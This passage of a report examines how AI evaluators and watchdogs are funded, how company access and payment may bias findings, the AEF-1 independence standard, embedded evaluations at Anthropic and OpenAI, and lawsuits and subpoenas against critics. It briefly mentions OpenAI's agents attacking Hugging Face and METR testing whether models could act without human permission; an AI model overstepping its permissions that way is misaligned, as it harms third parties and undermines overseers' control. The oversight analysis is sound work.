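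In January 2026 Apollo also turned to investors. It left the nonprofit that had hosted it and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Apollo Research (2026) expected more demand than it could meet as a nonprofit. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, joined by Macroscopic Ventures and others. The money is for a separate team that builds products such as monitoring software for AI coding agents. Some philanthropic money still supports Apollo's research and governance work. Apollo reserved one board seat, and will reserve another when the board grows, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission above other considerations.

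The four organisations draw the line in different places:

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Other main sources |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but large amounts of free tokens | Foundations, individual donors, some government money |
| Transluce | None in 2025, though its policy allows paid work | Donations, including 38% of revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic employees |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market prices | Investors, some philanthropy |
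| Epoch AI | Fees for benchmarks and evaluations | Mostly Coefficient Giving |

AI companies give METR free tokens. An organisation that runs long agent tasks could easily spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on tokens at market prices, so METR may still depend on the companies to do the same work, even with "no company funding".

### Why project grants don't suit monitoring

A project grant pays for a defined piece of work with an end date. This works well for a single study of how chatbots handle election news, but monitoring has no natural end, and its record becomes more valuable the longer it runs. If one grant ends in June and the next starts in October, the record has a permanent gap, and the only person who understands the software may have taken another job.

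All twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues examined in their November 2026 paper relied on time-limited resources, such as research grants, cloud credits or a place in an international testing exercise. As far as public documents show, none combined a permanent team, dedicated computing power and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI Safety Institute came closest, with a team and a mandate but no documented computing power of its own.

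Several of these projects were small groups testing models through the access they could buy or borrow:

- Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in African languages, covered models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several of the co-authors were affiliated with a model provider.
- IrokoBench, which also tests African languages, needed five separate sources of credits. Its team had to apply for each one, and each had a time limit.
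- SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, had no outside funding. It used university hardware and some rented computing power, and volunteers labelled the data.
- Sunbird AI in Uganda used a grant from the Hewlett Foundation for a study of speech recognition that needed only about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips.

Sunbird and SAfriSenti had the most control over their work, which suggests that a small team can do a good independent study cheaply. However, neither had secured computing power beyond the project. The evidence is limited because Adan and colleagues relied on public documents, which may omit some arrangements, and because two of the twelve projects ran no models. The problem also exists outside Africa, as DailyBench's 40-day run shows.

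The size of grants is another obstacle. The watchdog in the earlier budget example needs about $67,000 a year for queries, automatic grading and a half-time employee. The bulletin's figures for 2025 give the following averages:

| Funder | AI safety grants | Total | Average grant | Would fund the watchdog for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 226 | $400 million | $1.8 million | 26 years |
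| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 89 | $35 million | $393,000 | 6 years |
| Schmidt Sciences | 27 | $10 million | $370,000 | 5 to 6 years |
| Manifund | 234 | $6 million | $26,000 | 5 months |

Grant sizes vary widely, and a few very large grants can raise the averages a good deal. A tiny watchdog would still most likely start with a funder like Manifund, an online platform that can approve a grant within days, and would then need a new grant two or three times a year. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, enough to run this watchdog for a month to three years. In mid-2026 the fund was in a transitional period and warned of delays.

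The richest funders could pay for a small watchdog's whole operation with a tiny fraction of their budgets. But finding, assessing and checking on a watchdog can take nearly as much work for a $67,000 grant as for a $1 million one. Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research instead of applications, which favours organisations that its staff already know.

Reserves matter more to a watchdog than the size of any single grant. Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post that cites Redwood's tax filing. A watchdog without savings would have closed within weeks, but Redwood drew on its reserves and carried on, although its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years.

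### Selling the findings

Subscriptions could free a watchdog from grants. At $5 a month, the example watchdog would need about 1,100 subscribers to cover its costs. That is plausible, but most people want to know whether a chatbot has got worse only when they notice a problem. And once the watchdog publishes an important finding, newspapers will repeat it, so people can read it without subscribing.

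NewsGuard supports itself by licensing its ratings of news sites to businesses. Its chatbot audits draw on a database of false claims that it also sells. A watchdog that has only its audits to sell cannot fund itself this way.

Economists call this kind of information a public good, because everyone can benefit from it whether or not they pay. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out the consequence for AI tests. Let *I* be the money invested in a test, *B* the quality of the test, *V* the value of that quality to society and *C* the cost. Society gains from more investment until the benefit of the next dollar equals its cost:

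V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private tester collects only a fraction α of the value, so it stops when

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Suppose another $10,000 of testing would give the public warnings worth $30,000, but the tester could earn only a fifth of that. The tester would spend $10,000 to earn $6,000, so it wouldn't run the test, even though society would gain $20,000 from it.

Part of the paper's data comes from micro1, which supplies experts to AI developers and might like the conclusion that expert judgement is scarce and expensive. The argument about underinvestment doesn't depend on that data. It applies even more strongly to watchdogs than to makers of difficult benchmarks, because AI companies will pay for a test that helps them improve their models, but few will pay a watchdog to measure, for example, how often those models refuse to discuss abortion.

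### What happened when LMArena turned commercial

Arena, formerly LMArena, shows how much money a popular evaluator can make by selling to the companies whose models it ranks. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its website compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Arena's founders set up a company in April 2025, and it has since raised $450 million in three rounds. Investors put in $100 million in May 2025. The venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led a $150 million round in January 2026 that valued the company at $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led a $200 million round that October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation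 Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Salesforce's investment arm and Andreessen Horowitz also took part.

Arena earns its income by selling AI labs and other businesses detailed analysis of how Arena's users judge their models, a service it launched in September 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that sales reached an annual rate of $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the income could fall quickly if a few large labs cut back.

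The voters are still unpaid. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports 5 million of them and notes that Mercor, which supplies expert graders, charges labs $60 to $200 an hour. Unpaid labour kept the university project's costs low, and it is now a large part of why the company is profitable to own.

The public leaderboard has survived, and Arena has added new rankings, including an index of how far AI departs from human values in real use, so commercial money has paid for more public information. But Arena's chief executive told TechCrunch that it competes "for the same dollar" as companies that help developers refine their models. Investors who paid 31 times its annual sales rate will expect it to win much more of that spending, so the customers Arena most needs to please are the labs it ranks.

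Most watchdogs also cannot fund themselves by selling data to labs, as Arena does. Arena sells data on human preferences, which labs can use to make their products more popular. A monitor of political bias or false news would have to change what it measures before labs wanted to buy its data, and it might then no longer do the job the public needs.

### Monitors that closed or shrank

DailyBench is the clearest case of an AI monitor that stopped for lack of money. AI Stupid Level is still running but is up for sale. A buyer might fund it more steadily, or might mainly want its audience and data.

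Venture capital doesn't guarantee survival either. Yupp, Arena's only remaining direct competitor, also asked the public to compare AI models. It raised $33 million but shut down in March 2026.

Few other closures are on record, but small projects rarely announce that they have run out of money. More often the developer stops paying the API bill, the charts stop updating, and the website stays online with results for outdated models.

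## Does dependence on AI companies bias the findings?

There is little direct evidence on whether AI evaluators' findings change with who pays them or gives them access, but there are good reasons to worry. METR has admitted that its relationships with AI companies affected some of its judgement calls, and companies can remove the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions. This matters to small watchdogs because an agreement with a developer would solve several of their problems.

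### Four routes of influence

A company can influence an evaluator by paying it, deciding whether to invite it back, hiring its staff, and controlling what it publishes.

Researchers have studied the effect of funding on findings most closely in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers on industry funding and the results of drug and device studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that a treatment worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual quality checks did not explain the gap, so it may come from subtler choices, such as which rival treatment to test a drug against. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide how hard to push a model for a bad answer and whether a borderline reply counts as a failure. Payment can also distort inspections. In an experiment in the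 Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them.

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies may still want them to give it access again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about this pressure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, and METR assessed whether those models could run on their own without human permission. METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It had a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but it creates a bias if an evaluator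 is stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones.

The effect of staff moving between AI companies and watchdogs is harder to judge. Someone who used to work at OpenAI knows where to look for problems there, but may also have friends at the company or hope to return. AI companies can usually pay much more than a nonprofit, so even an evaluator without a formal offer can be aware that a better-paid job is possible.

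Companies' control over publication can bias the public record even if every evaluator is honest. METR let each company in its project withdraw silently at any point before the company had approved the release of its private information. Suppose evaluators assess ten companies on such terms and find serious problems at four. If two of those four withdraw, the public sees eight reports, two of which describe serious problems. The apparent rate of serious problems is then 25 percent instead of 40 percent.

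Bias is a separate problem from loss of public trust. A correct finding can still do little good if people suspect that the company bought it. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Disclosure can help an evaluator pass this test of trust, but it doesn't remove any bias.

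### What the AEF-1 standard requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, SecureBio and Transluce, published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025. It runs to about 19 pages and ends with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. The main rules are these:

- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- A developer may pay for an evaluation, but the payment must not depend on the findings.
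- The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including equity stakes and staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.
- The evaluator needs enough access and resources for the job, and must report what it had.
- The evaluator chooses its methods and writes its own conclusions. It may withhold dangerous information or protected intellectual property, but must disclose whether this affects its conclusions.

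SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people cause biological harm, follows these rules while still taking some company money. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts nothing from others, and discloses in each public report whether the company paid. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't use redactions to hide a poor result. To check whether the test questions it shares have leaked, SecureBio keeps others completely private and compares a model's scores on the two sets.

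The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AEF-1 mostly describes how an evaluator should conduct and report an assessment, whereas the letter contains demands for AI companies. The Forum asks companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees and to let evaluators speak directly to the board. It also asks them to use several evaluators, allow them to publish their disagreements, and put time limits on redactions. Finally, it asks that evaluators be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding after an unflattering report.

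The letter also sets a stricter financial rule that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they examine. On 18 September 2026, the day the Forum published the letter, Anthropic announced an embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, that appears to break this rule. Accenture is also the largest business user of Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

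### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, an academic researcher, has made the most detailed case against the Forum. His first post, on 28 November 2026, maps the links between AI companies, billionaires, their charities and the evaluators those charities fund. He asks how people would react if an oil investor's charity funded the groups that inspected BP and Shell. The post gives good reasons for distrust but doesn't identify a finding that these links changed. He says his argument concerns perception and legitimacy as well as actual influence.

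People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which did not reassure him. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists what he considers loopholes in AEF-1.

The clearest concerns recent and future jobs. The AEF-1 checklist asks whether staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. It doesn't ask whether they left last month or have an offer for next month. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

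- One member of METR's team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. But Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures in the same report, so METR did tell readers about the conflict even though the checklist didn't require it.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. METR's website lists him among its technical staff. The report's checklist doesn't mention his previous job. *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI after warning that its economic research was turning into advocacy, so any bias could well have run against the company.
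- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

These examples show that the checklist is too narrow, and a question about the previous four years would be easy to add. The job talks are the most worrying example because the company could still reward or punish that evaluator. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its rules for embedded evaluators cover conflict disclosures and go further than the checklist by also covering cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between two organisations.

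Bak-Coleman's second objection is that AEF-1 forbids an evaluator from being controlled by the developer it examines, but not by that developer's competitors. His example is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that the public record does not show that Anthropic has any control. A small stake also falls far short of control. Goodfire's ties to OpenAI may matter more. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

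He also argues that AEF-1 misses many family ties and doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and sets up an evaluator with money from their father, who has invested in the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

The point about donors applies even to METR, which bans gifts from employees of frontier AI companies but not from investors in those companies. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both funded by early investors in Anthropic. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from employees of AI companies, which at least lets readers judge for themselves.

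Disclosure forms can't solve the problem of future access. An evaluator may fear that a company won't invite it back after a harsh report, even if the company makes no threat. METR's account of its own decisions is better evidence for this objection than any of Bak-Coleman's examples.

### What evaluators agreed to in 2026

Embedded evaluation grew quickly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders the kind of access their employees have, but their agreements differ considerably.

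| Evaluator | Access | Company's control over publication | Payment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | No veto, but can require some redactions | None | Began in October 2026 |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can redact confidential information | None | First of two planned assessments |
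| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and staff | Can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear; Apollo's policy is to charge market rates | Four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Six weeks |
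| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Goodfire will publish some findings; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Newest models, with less access than METR | More limited rights to publish than METR | Anthropic | Five years |

METR has the best terms of the six. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this test. It is less clear whether METR meets the operational part, because its six staff use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, and it relies on free tokens from AI companies.

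Accenture's arrangement is harder to reconcile with that principle. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic argued that the money should come from a common pool or the government, but neither exists yet. If Anthropic's entire share went to Accenture, it would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue. Accenture could survive losing the evaluation work, whereas a small watchdog that got most of its income from one such contract could not. But Accenture also faces pressure from its wider business with Anthropic and its wish to sell AI services to its own clients.

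OpenAI's agreements are narrower than Anthropic's agreement with METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Its unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take complaints. This is valuable protection, but the public has to rely on the committee to act on anything OpenAI redacts.

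Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as an essential part of the agreement.

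In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly abandoning its promise of employee-like access. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

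*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This protects the public when the problem is a security flaw. But if the finding is about how a model discusses an election, OpenAI could change the model before the report is published, and other watchdogs could no longer check the result.

### Did access make METR softer on Anthropic?

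METR has published enough about Anthropic to allow a rough check for bias. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with poorly designed questions, and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

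A review in October covered a different part of Anthropic's next risk report. The older terms still applied, so Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning.

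METR could reach this judgement partly because it had read a private version of the risk report. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in private, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible. A monitor that Anthropic had not invited could not have discovered this difference. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

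METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since speeding up competitors could make AI more dangerous. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

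These reports show that access did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic, but they can't rule out that it had some effect, because nobody can compare them with what METR would have written if it had not hoped to be invited back. METR is also an unusually favourable case, because it has many donors and a strong reputation, and Anthropic would attract bad publicity if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. A three-person watchdog would have much less bargaining power.

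### FrontierMath and OpenAI's undisclosed funding

The FrontierMath case damaged trust without clearly showing bias. Epoch AI launched this test of advanced mathematics in November 2024, when no model could solve more than 2 percent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Until then, the public did not know that OpenAI had paid for the problems or that it could see most of them.

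Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test.

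In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored only about 10 percent, much lower than the score OpenAI had reported. There are innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI's score came from an earlier version of o3 that used far more computing power, and Epoch had also changed the set of problems. OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score for o3 with less computing power, close to Epoch's result. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

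Epoch can compare a model's results on the 250 problems that OpenAI has seen with its results on the 50 that Epoch held back. This is a good safeguard, but 50 problems can't reveal a small advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25 percent on both groups, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 0.067

A gap of up to about 13 percentage points could therefore easily be due to chance. Moderate cheating could go undetected, and an honest company would struggle to prove that it hadn't cheated.

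AEF-1 would have required Epoch to disclose OpenAI's payment and its ownership of the problems in any evaluation that followed the standard. Timely disclosure would have prevented most of the scandal, though competitors could still have objected that OpenAI had seen the problems and they hadn't.

### Private testing on LMArena

The dispute over LMArena concerned special access for companies rather than secret payments. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million contests between 243 models from 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected contests from the public website and asked the anonymous models who had made them, which helped them count the models that companies were testing privately.

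"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. A company could test many versions and release only the one that scored best, which can raise a score through luck alone. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. To check how much luck matters, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052.

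The large companies also received more data about what voters like. The researchers estimated that OpenAI got 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 percent. Training a small model on more of this data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. An AI judge, rather than human voters, graded that test, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have risen on the leaderboard.

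LMArena replied that any provider could submit models for testing, and that a company that chose to submit fewer was not treated unfairly. It also disputed several of the figures. Its best argument was that it published a score only for the model a company actually released, so companies couldn't advertise their highest test result. It said the paper's simulation was like calling the best shooter in basketball merely lucky. If LMArena collected enough new votes after a release, most of the luck would disappear. But a company that had tried 27 versions would still know more about what pleases voters than one that had tried two, so the ranking would partly measure how much testing each company had done.

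Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose AI models compete on the leaderboard. This is also a conflict of interest, but other researchers could check much of the evidence, and LMArena did not deny that private testing took place.

The case doesn't show that companies bought higher scores. The private testing began before LMArena became a company and long before it started selling evaluations to AI labs. LMArena also didn't always side with its largest participants. When Meta used a special chat version of Llama 4 to reach second place in April 2025, LMArena publicly criticised Meta and tested the standard version, which came 32nd. But LMArena depended on developers for new models, and private testing gave developers a reason to cooperate.

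### What an uninvited monitor gains and loses

An uninvited monitor avoids many of these pressures. A company can't choose the monitor's staff, remove evidence from its report or ask for time to fix a problem before publication. Such monitoring can be useful. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, for example, detected private testing partly by asking anonymous models questions that any visitor could have asked.

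However, an uninvited monitor sees much less than one working with the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how well a company monitors its own models, and outside testers can learn almost nothing about that through an API. The argument is sound, although Apollo Research benefits from it because it sells evaluations and has since become an embedded evaluator.

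Access granted by the company matters less for questions about what the public receives. Transluce can't publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models, so its public findings will cover models that OpenAI has already released. An uninvited monitor can test those too, although it can't read their raw reasoning or the company's internal test results. That extra access adds little to a study of whether ChatGPT repeats false news stories.

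Embedded work also requires more people than most small watchdogs have. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or 24 months of staff time. A three-person watchdog would need its entire staff for eight months to do the same work, and would probably have to stop its regular tests. If it keeps testing uninvited but hopes to join an embedded programme later, it has already lost some independence, because the companies it tests will decide whether to let it in.

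## What can be done to a watchdog that publishes unwelcome findings?

A company can sue a watchdog over its findings, or use a court case to demand its private documents. A government can investigate it, discourage customers from buying its services, or try to deport its foreign staff. Several targets have won in court, but the fight can cost millions of dollars. The best-documented cases involve groups that monitor social media or campaign on AI policy, rather than groups that test AI models, but they are the best guide to what a model tester might face.

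### Why a weak claim can ruin a small organisation

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Suppose a company sues a watchdog for $1 million and has a 5 percent chance of winning. The watchdog's expected loss in damages is $50,000. If its defence costs $300,000, it has to pay its lawyers six times that amount, even if its report was entirely true. The company may spend just as much, but a firm with billions in revenue can easily afford it.

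A lawsuit takes up a watchdog's time as well as its money. If the case survives its first stage, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The watchdog then has to search its emails, drafts and test records, and a lawyer should check them before anyone hands them over. In a three-person organisation, the person searching probably also runs the tests, so testing may pause, leaving a gap in the test record. Donors may also withhold funding because their names could become public or because they don't want their grants to pay for lawyers.

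### What a company has to prove

Defamation means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must also prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it was true. A large AI company would very likely count as a public figure. Business disparagement is a related claim about false statements that cost a company sales, and the company has to show what it lost.

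These rules favour a careful watchdog. A watchdog that saved the answers can easily defend the statement "The endpoint refused 300 of 2,500 questions". "The company is hiding the truth about abortion" is riskier, because it asserts a motive that an outsider can't see. Publishers have less protection in Ireland and England, where they generally have to prove that a damaging statement was true or rely on another defence, such as honest opinion.

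A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a lawsuit meant to silence a critic. Most American states have laws against them. Under California's law, a watchdog that is sued must first show that the claim arises from its speech on a public issue. The company must then show that its claim has some merit, usually before it can demand documents. If the company can't, the judge dismisses the claim and the company pays the watchdog's legal fees.

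The United States has no federal anti-SLAPP law, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply the state ones. Federal courts in California largely do, but the appeals court that covers Texas decided in 2019 that federal judges there should not apply the Texas law as it then stood. A watchdog's protection can therefore depend on where a company sues it. In the European Union, a 2024 directive provides for early dismissal of clearly unfounded cross-border cases, and member states had until May 2026 to adopt it.

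### X Corp. against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that researches and campaigns against online abuse and falsehoods. In 2023 X Corp., which owns X, sued CCDH over its reports that hate speech and misinformation were thriving on the platform. X did not sue for defamation, so it didn't have to prove that the reports were false. Its claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. X argued that CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping posts, or collecting them with software, and sought compensation for lost advertisers.

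A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH on 25 March 2024. He concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech, and he applied California's anti-SLAPP law to the state-law claims. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, the institute and other civil liberties groups had objected in the case to companies using contract claims to get damages for harm to their reputation without meeting the standards of defamation law. X appealed, so the dismissal may not have been final.

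An AI company could sue a watchdog on the same theory. A watchdog must accept the terms of service before sending a prompt, and Anthropic's consumer terms mention reputational harm. The CCDH ruling makes such a suit less attractive in California, but it doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

### X Corp. against Media Matters

Media Matters for America, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the media, reported in November 2023 that X had shown major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised "a thermonuclear lawsuit", according to ACLU of DC's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). X sued for business disparagement and interference with its advertising contracts, filing in Texas although neither organisation had its headquarters there at the time.

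X argued mainly that Media Matters had manufactured the result. It said the group's researchers used an account that followed only extremists and large brands, then refreshed the page until the advertisements appeared where the researchers wanted them. Media Matters replied that the advertisements really had appeared there. An AI company could make the same complaint about a watchdog that asks a chatbot for propaganda, as NewsGuard does in a third of its prompts. The watchdog should therefore publish its prompts and the number of attempts, and explain how closely its tests resemble ordinary use.

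In August 2024 the Texas judge let the case go ahead. Robertson reported in *Judge who owns Tesla stock greenlights X lawsuit against critics* that Musk's legal campaign had already caused layoffs at Media Matters. The two sides then spent much of 2025 arguing over whether to move the case to California. Brewer (2026) reported in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists* that in April 2026 the judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process. Almost two and a half years after X sued, the two sides were only just finishing their fight over documents.

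X also sued in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters persuaded a judge in California to block the foreign cases, but an appeals court overturned that order in December 2025. The court held that Media Matters had waited too long to invoke X's terms of service, which specify where disputes should be heard. Media Matters had fought in Ireland for more than a year without raising this clause, according to MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025). A small watchdog without a lawyer in the first weeks of a case could easily make a similar mistake.

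Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). Media Matters also had to fight an investigation by the attorney general of Texas. A federal appeals court found that it was the target of "a government campaign of retaliation", as quoted in Media Matters' *U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rules*. Few small watchdogs could afford even one of these cases.

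### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. In an American federal lawsuit, a lawyer can issue one without first asking the judge, even to people who aren't parties to the case. The recipient can object, and if the two sides can't agree, a judge decides. But the recipient has only a couple of weeks to object and needs a lawyer to do it well.

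In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. It did so through a lawsuit that Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, brought against it in 2024 for abandoning its original mission. Particle News' *OpenAI’s Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit* reports that six had no part in the lawsuit and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. These groups campaign for rules and watch how AI companies behave, but they don't test models.

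Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company and supported SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. In August 2025, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, says a sheriff's deputy knocked as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53.

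The Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Johnston's roommate texted him on 19 August that a man was at the door with legal documents. Johnston said OpenAI demanded his group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, and asked what the group had told former OpenAI employees and potential investors. In subpoenas seen by reporters, OpenAI also asked for donor information and every message that mentioned Musk, Meta or its head, Mark Zuckerberg.

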